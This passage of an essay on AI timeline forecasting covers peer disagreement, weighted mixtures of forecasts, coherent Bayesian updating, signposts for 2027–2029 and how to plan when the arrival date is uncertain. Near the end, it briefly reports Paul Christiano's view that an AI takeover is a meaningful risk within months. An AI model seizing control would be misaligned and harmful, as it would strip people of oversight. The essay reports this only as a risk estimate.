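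Forecasters can also misjudge how much new evidence will change their views. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better modelling and evidence had made it "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic helped move Eli Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

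### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord argues in his essay for Forethought that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Very capable people have disagreed about AI for years, though nearly all of them have moved their dates earlier in response to the evidence. They come from different fields and rely on knowledge that no single person can check. Someone whose plausible dates span only a few years must think that people with other dates have almost no chance of seeing the matter more clearly, but Ord points out that between equals, the other person sees more clearly half the time.

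Ord adds that the experts' forecasts are already broad. Epoch AI collected leading estimates in 2023, and each had at least 50 years between its 10% and 90% dates. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He gives it about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years.

A broad distribution only loosely limits the probability of arrival by 2030. Kokotajlo's distribution from January 2026 had an 80% interval of more than 20 years, yet it gave a 63% chance of arrival before January 2033. Ord's argument is a strong reason to reject a forecast of 2% or 95% by 2030, but it is no help in choosing between 20% and 40%.

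Part of the disagreement that Ord relies on comes from people using different definitions. But Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed when answering the same question in their November 2026 conversation. Kokotajlo gave a probability of more than 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Erdil still took the possibility seriously, even though the opening section of his April 2025 interview with Patel is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

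### When informed people disagree

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. David Christensen gives a standard example in *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Two friends often work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and they make mistakes equally rarely. One evening, one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less sure of their own answer and take the other's about as seriously.

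In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga defends the view that a peer's judgement deserves the same weight as one's own. Two equally good judges who watch a long series of horse races will sometimes disagree about which horse won. If one of them gives her own judgement more weight whenever they disagree, she will come to believe that she has been right more often, and after enough races she will conclude that she is the better judge without having checked any results.

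In reply, Thomas Kelly has argued that the quality of the reasoning matters as well as the number of people on each side. The friend who did the sum correctly has better grounds for her answer than the friend who made a mistake. That is true, but it is little help with AI, because nobody can yet check the reasoning on each side for mistakes the way the friends could recheck their sum.

Elga also accepts that people are rarely peers on large, complicated questions. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected matters, so each has reasons to consider the other unreliable on the subject. Kokotajlo and Erdil similarly differ over what benchmarks mean and how much chips limit research, so each may think the other has made a series of mistakes. That might excuse them from meeting in the middle, but it doesn't excuse an outsider, who has no good way to tell which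 of them is mistaken.

People who work with the same data can still make different forecasts. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. They disagreed about how to interpret AI's uneven progress, especially whether the ability to act as an agent is much harder to build than specialised intelligence, and more figures on chips or revenue would not have settled that.

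Other disagreements arise because some people have seen things that others haven't, such as unreleased models or the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. If METR's researchers know everything an outsider knows and more, and reason equally well, the outsider should adopt their view instead of a compromise between the two.

But outsiders can't check whether METR weighed the secret evidence well. According to 80,000 Hours, METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic conceded in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Inside knowledge also doesn't always lead to early dates, since Erdil, who expects later ones, now works at Google DeepMind. A reasonable outsider should give extra weight to the views of people with inside knowledge, but shouldn't rely on those views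 alone.

### Testing the extreme claims

In February 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030". If "almost certainly" means 95%, then the combined chance of everything that could delay such AI beyond 2030 is only 5%.

It doesn't fit. That same month, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2030. Suppose an invasion would halve the chance of AI arriving on time, and nothing else could possibly delay it. The chance of arrival by 2030 would then be

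1 − (0.25 × 0.5) = 87.5%

An invasion in late 2029 would matter less, which would raise the figure somewhat. But the calculation leaves out recession, regulation, chip shortages, the possibility that AI stays poor at messy work, and a deliberate slowdown, which Amodei himself called for in September 2026. The progress in coding and mathematics since he wrote justifies a higher probability for 2030 than most people gave in early 2025, but not one as high as 95%.

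Other people claim that AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely. One of the most detailed arguments for this view is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders. They list ten things that must all go right, from inventing the necessary algorithms to avoiding war, and estimate the chance of each one assuming the others go right. Multiplying the ten estimates gives 0.4%.

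A product of ten numbers is very sensitive to modest errors in each of them. If every step had an 85% chance, the product would be about 20%. People also find it hard to estimate a step as if the earlier ones had succeeded. If AI could already learn almost any job, investors would have far more reason to pay for chip factories, and the AI could help to design robots. Anyone who estimates those steps while picturing today's world will set their probabilities too low.

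A very low probability is easier to defend for a very demanding milestone, such as machines that could do every occupation, including manual ones. Giving a very low probability to AI that does almost all cognitive tasks would require ignoring many informed people. A person who starts at 2% and gives a tenth of the weight to people who say 50% ends up at 6.8%. Someone who starts at 95% and gives a fifth of the weight to people who say 20% ends up at 80%.

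### How to mix forecasts

Those two calculations are weighted mixtures. For any date t,

P(t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + …

where each P is one forecaster's probability of arrival by that date and the weights w add up to 1. If we take Kokotajlo's answer as 50% and Erdil's as 20%, equal weights give 35% for an intelligence explosion before 2029. Giving Kokotajlo three-quarters of the weight raises the result to 42.5%, and giving Erdil three-quarters lowers it to 27.5%. A reader who can't decide which of them is more reliable can still narrow the answer to a range of 15 percentage points.

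The same method works for whole distributions. Ord suggests that mixing the forecasts for remote work that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil gave in 2023 is a reasonable approach. The table uses their medians and assumes, for simplicity, that each forecaster expected the same chance of arrival every year.

| Forecaster | Median | Chance within four years | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years away | 50% | 7 months to 13 years |
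| Cotra | 13 years | 19% | 2 to 43 years |
| Erdil | 40 years | 7% | 6 to 133 years |
| Equal mixture | 11.5 years | 25% | 1.3 to 73 years |

The average of the three medians is 19 years, much later than the mixture's median of 11.5 years. Averaging probabilities is better than averaging dates, because a single very late forecast can make the average date later and hide the large chance of early arrival.

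The weights should change with time. If the milestone has not arrived after four years, Kokotajlo's forecast will have done worse than the others, because it gave that outcome only a 50% chance. Its weight then falls from a third to 22%, while Cotra's rises from a third to 36% and Erdil's to 42%. The chance of arrival in the next four years falls from 25% to 21%.

Averaging forecasts only makes sense if they are about the same milestone. It can also be too cautious. If two people start at 50% and each finds separate evidence that raises them to 80%, their combined evidence supports 94%, while averaging their forecasts gives only 80%. But AI forecasters mostly use the same reports and charts, so averaging is usually safer.

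### Deciding in advance how evidence will count

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 40% chance by 2030 and is waiting for a particular sign, such as an AI that can run a research project alone. She thinks the sign has a 40% chance of appearing next year and would raise her forecast to 70%. Her forecast today has to equal the average of her possible future forecasts, weighted by how likely each one is:

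0.40 = (0.4 × 0.70) + (0.6 × 0.20)

So if the sign doesn't appear, she has to drop to 20%. People often skip this step, raising their forecast when something impressive happens but leaving it unchanged when nothing does. If she would stay at 40% without the sign, the weighted average of her two possible forecasts is 52%, and that should already be her forecast.

Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) follows the rule. It lowers the estimated chance of fully automated AI research before 2028, because the unusually fast progress that had seemed quite plausible for 2025 had not appeared by the time OpenAI released GPT-5. It also sees a reasonable case for raising the chance that this happens by 2033, since the same months made METR's fairly fast trend look more dependable, but it doesn't find that this outweighs the reasons to lower it.

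Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) applies the rule to people's fears. Many people suspect that they would worry more about AI if they saw a very advanced system up close. If they can predict that reaction, Carlsmith argues, they should worry more now. The rule also limits how much anyone can expect their view to change. Someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance can put at most a 20% chance on later raising that estimate to 50%, because 20% of 50% is already 10%.

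Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the reaction to METR's report. Staff at AI companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research. Six weeks before the report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Suppose someone had been 80% sure that METR would find a large acceleration, and knew that such a finding would raise their forecast to 45%. Even if the opposite finding would have taken them to zero, their forecast beforehand should have been at least 36% (80% of 45%), so a forecast of 30% would have been incoherent.

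People who expected a much smaller acceleration, as Ryan Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project did, were right to change their forecasts a lot. This is true even if Mowshowitz is right that they should have expected more.

The size of the change depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the forecast is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance if false)

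Suppose someone gives transformative AI by 2030 a 30% chance. If they think METR's findings were three times as likely if it is coming by then as if it isn't, they should raise that to 56%. If they think the findings were only twice as likely, they should raise it to 46%.

Some evidence favors the lower ratio. A Chinese account of the report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), explains that METR's 1.9x reflects faster growth in Anthropic's benchmark index, from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x, depending on how hard it assumed the questions were. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Someone convinced by their analysis should still raise the forecast, but by less than the AI Futures Project did.

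### Learning and noise

A forecaster's median date for a milestone can move repeatedly without the forecaster having made a mistake. If the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the median is always about seven years away. Each year that passes without it pushes the median a year later, even if the forecaster has learned nothing new about the yearly chance. A forecaster is easier to judge by tracking the probability they give that the milestone arrives by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030.

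A simple test for whether such a probability moves too much is to add up the squares of its changes until the answer is known. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin show in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021) that, for a coherent forecaster, this sum equals p(1 − p) on average, where p is the starting probability.

A coherent forecaster who starts at 40% should expect the squared changes in their forecast to add up to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, including the final jump to 0% or 100% when everyone learns the answer. A swing of 25 percentage points adds 0.25² = 0.0625, so four such swings add 0.25, slightly more than the expected total. An estimate that moves by 25 points from one day to the next is therefore mostly noise. A forecaster with this problem could write down a fresh number on ten different days and use the average.

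Noise can also come from rethinking old evidence. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, one forecaster placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. Without any new evidence, they then looked at their numbers more carefully, withdrew the comparison and admitted that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

The AI Futures Project has moved its dates for both reasons. The delay in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) came largely from a change of mind about how much AI would speed up research. The November revision looks more like learning, since the group made it in response to a measurement that was very unlikely under the model. But the group has now made large changes in both directions within a year, and both depended on its view of how much AI would speed up research. Its next median will probably differ by a year or more, and could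 move in either direction.

A shift in forecasts is more convincing if the forecasters said beforehand what would cause it. It is also more convincing if people who started with different views shift in the same direction for different reasons. If several people shift in the same week after reading the same report, their shifts are closer to one change of mind than to several.

### What should change the forecast between 2027 and 2029

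A forecaster can write down the important signs before they appear. The thresholds below are illustrative, but most follow from growth rates or targets that forecasters and companies have already published.

| When | Should raise the chance of transformative AI by 2030 | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2027 | An AI matches Nobel prizewinners in most disciplines, as Anthropic predicted | The best models still need close supervision on research tasks of a few days |
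| Autumn 2027 | Frontier AI revenue is above $550 billion a year | It is below $300 billion |
| End of 2027 | OpenAI's agents complete three-hour tasks from real work 80% of the time | They manage this only for tasks of less than half an hour |
| End of 2027 | Outside evaluators find progress at three times its old pace in several companies | Progress at Anthropic has returned to its old pace |
| Spring 2028 | OpenAI has a fully automated AI researcher | People still choose and check most of its experiments |
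| End of 2028 | Most large firms report that AI affects their profits | The share of firms that report any effect is still near 37% |
| 2029 | The world's AI computing power is still tripling each year | It grows by half or less, and algorithms are not improving any faster |

The sign from OpenAI's real work separates the two sides especially well. If Naam's figure of 16 minutes for October 2026 doubles every four months, it will reach three hours by the end of 2027. At the much slower rate that OpenAI's own 80% figures suggest, it will reach about 25 minutes by then.

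Suppose a forecaster starts at 40% and thinks the three-hour result has a 60% chance of happening if transformative AI is coming by 2030 and a 20% chance if it isn't. The result should raise the forecast to 67%, and its absence should lower it to 25%. Agents that reach only 25 minutes should lower the forecast more than agents that reach two hours, so a careful forecaster would set more than one threshold.

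Several of these signs would probably appear together, because a better method for training agents would also raise revenue and speed up research. Someone who has moved to 67% because of OpenAI's agents should move much less when revenue rises for the same reason.

How AI contributes to research also matters. The earliest dates would be more likely if AI began to make the important choices well than if the acceleration continued with people still making all of them. The Indian Express reports that METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role at Anthropic. Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing.

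A government order to halt frontier AI development should lower the forecast for transformative AI by 2030, even though the order itself would make the world more unusual.

### Planning without a date

People who accept that the date is uncertain can still plan badly. Ord warns government ministers against choosing whichever date suits them from the plausible range. He compares ministers who do this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also consider no eruption credible. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that if 30% of experts expect a plane to explode, passengers shouldn't conclude that it is safe, even though the other 70% may be right.

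Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is also a mistake, because it probably won't clear until the changes are under way. By then, governments will have time only for crude emergency measures.

The usual answer is to hedge, which means preparing for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and preparation is three times as useful if it does because so few people will be ready. Early arrival then deserves 43% of the effort:

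(0.2 × 3) ÷ (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 43%

Ord strongly recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge more in this way. But he thinks that people who already work on AI risk hedge heavily, and that some may have gone past hedging to betting on early arrival.

People who plan for AI to come early could lose a lot if it comes late. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, and other companies may lead the industry. China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to American export controls. Policies designed around the companies and politicians of 2026 may be useless by then. If advocates have spent those years saying that disaster was imminent, politicians may no longer listen to them. Ord therefore favours some work that doesn't depend on today's circumstances.

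Many valuable projects also take years. Ord's examples include founding research fields, starting organisations, earning doctorates and writing books. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. In 2009, Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined.

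He uses a book to work out how much an uncertain date should count against such projects. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and influence anyone. On Ord's view, there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first and the book comes too late. The project therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. Someone with earlier dates can repeat the calculation:

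| Chance that AI arrives before the project pays off | Value left | How many times better than a quick project it must be |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord, for a book) | 80% | 1.25 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 75% | 25% | 4 |

The last column assumes that the quick project will certainly finish in time. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a slow project can still be the best choice even with fairly early dates. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI. Someone who shares the AI Futures Project's November view might be at roughly 75%, and at that level only an exceptional book would be worth starting.

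People who favour urgent work have several replies, one of which Ord himself accepts. Far fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so an extra person achieves more today. In some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

Another reply is that some slow projects can be put off while people do urgent work. If the world is still fairly normal in 2030, a person can begin a doctorate then, but nobody can go back and prepare for an intelligence explosion in 2027. This is a good argument for an individual with both options, but a weaker one for a whole community, because a research field that nobody starts until 2030 won't have experienced people until well into the 2030s.

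Paul Christiano's position is the most urgent. He sees a meaningful risk of an AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and puts the chance of a disastrous end at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz's account of his interview with Patel. He wants the industry to pause progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment improve. A book in 2031 can't contribute to that. But many people have no influence over AI companies or governments and no relevant technical skills, so they can't contribute to it in other ways either. For them, a slow project may still be the most useful option.

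Mowshowitz concludes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it would take too long should the crucial events come in 2027, or if it has no fallback should they come later. A student who begins a four-year doctorate in 2027 could choose a subject that produces something useful in the first year and agree with her supervisor on what would make her leave early. An author could publish the main argument as an essay before writing the book. A government could train inspectors and draft emergency powers now, and decide in advance which of the signs in the table would make it use them. They would all lose little by taking these precautions if the crucial events didn't come until 2040.
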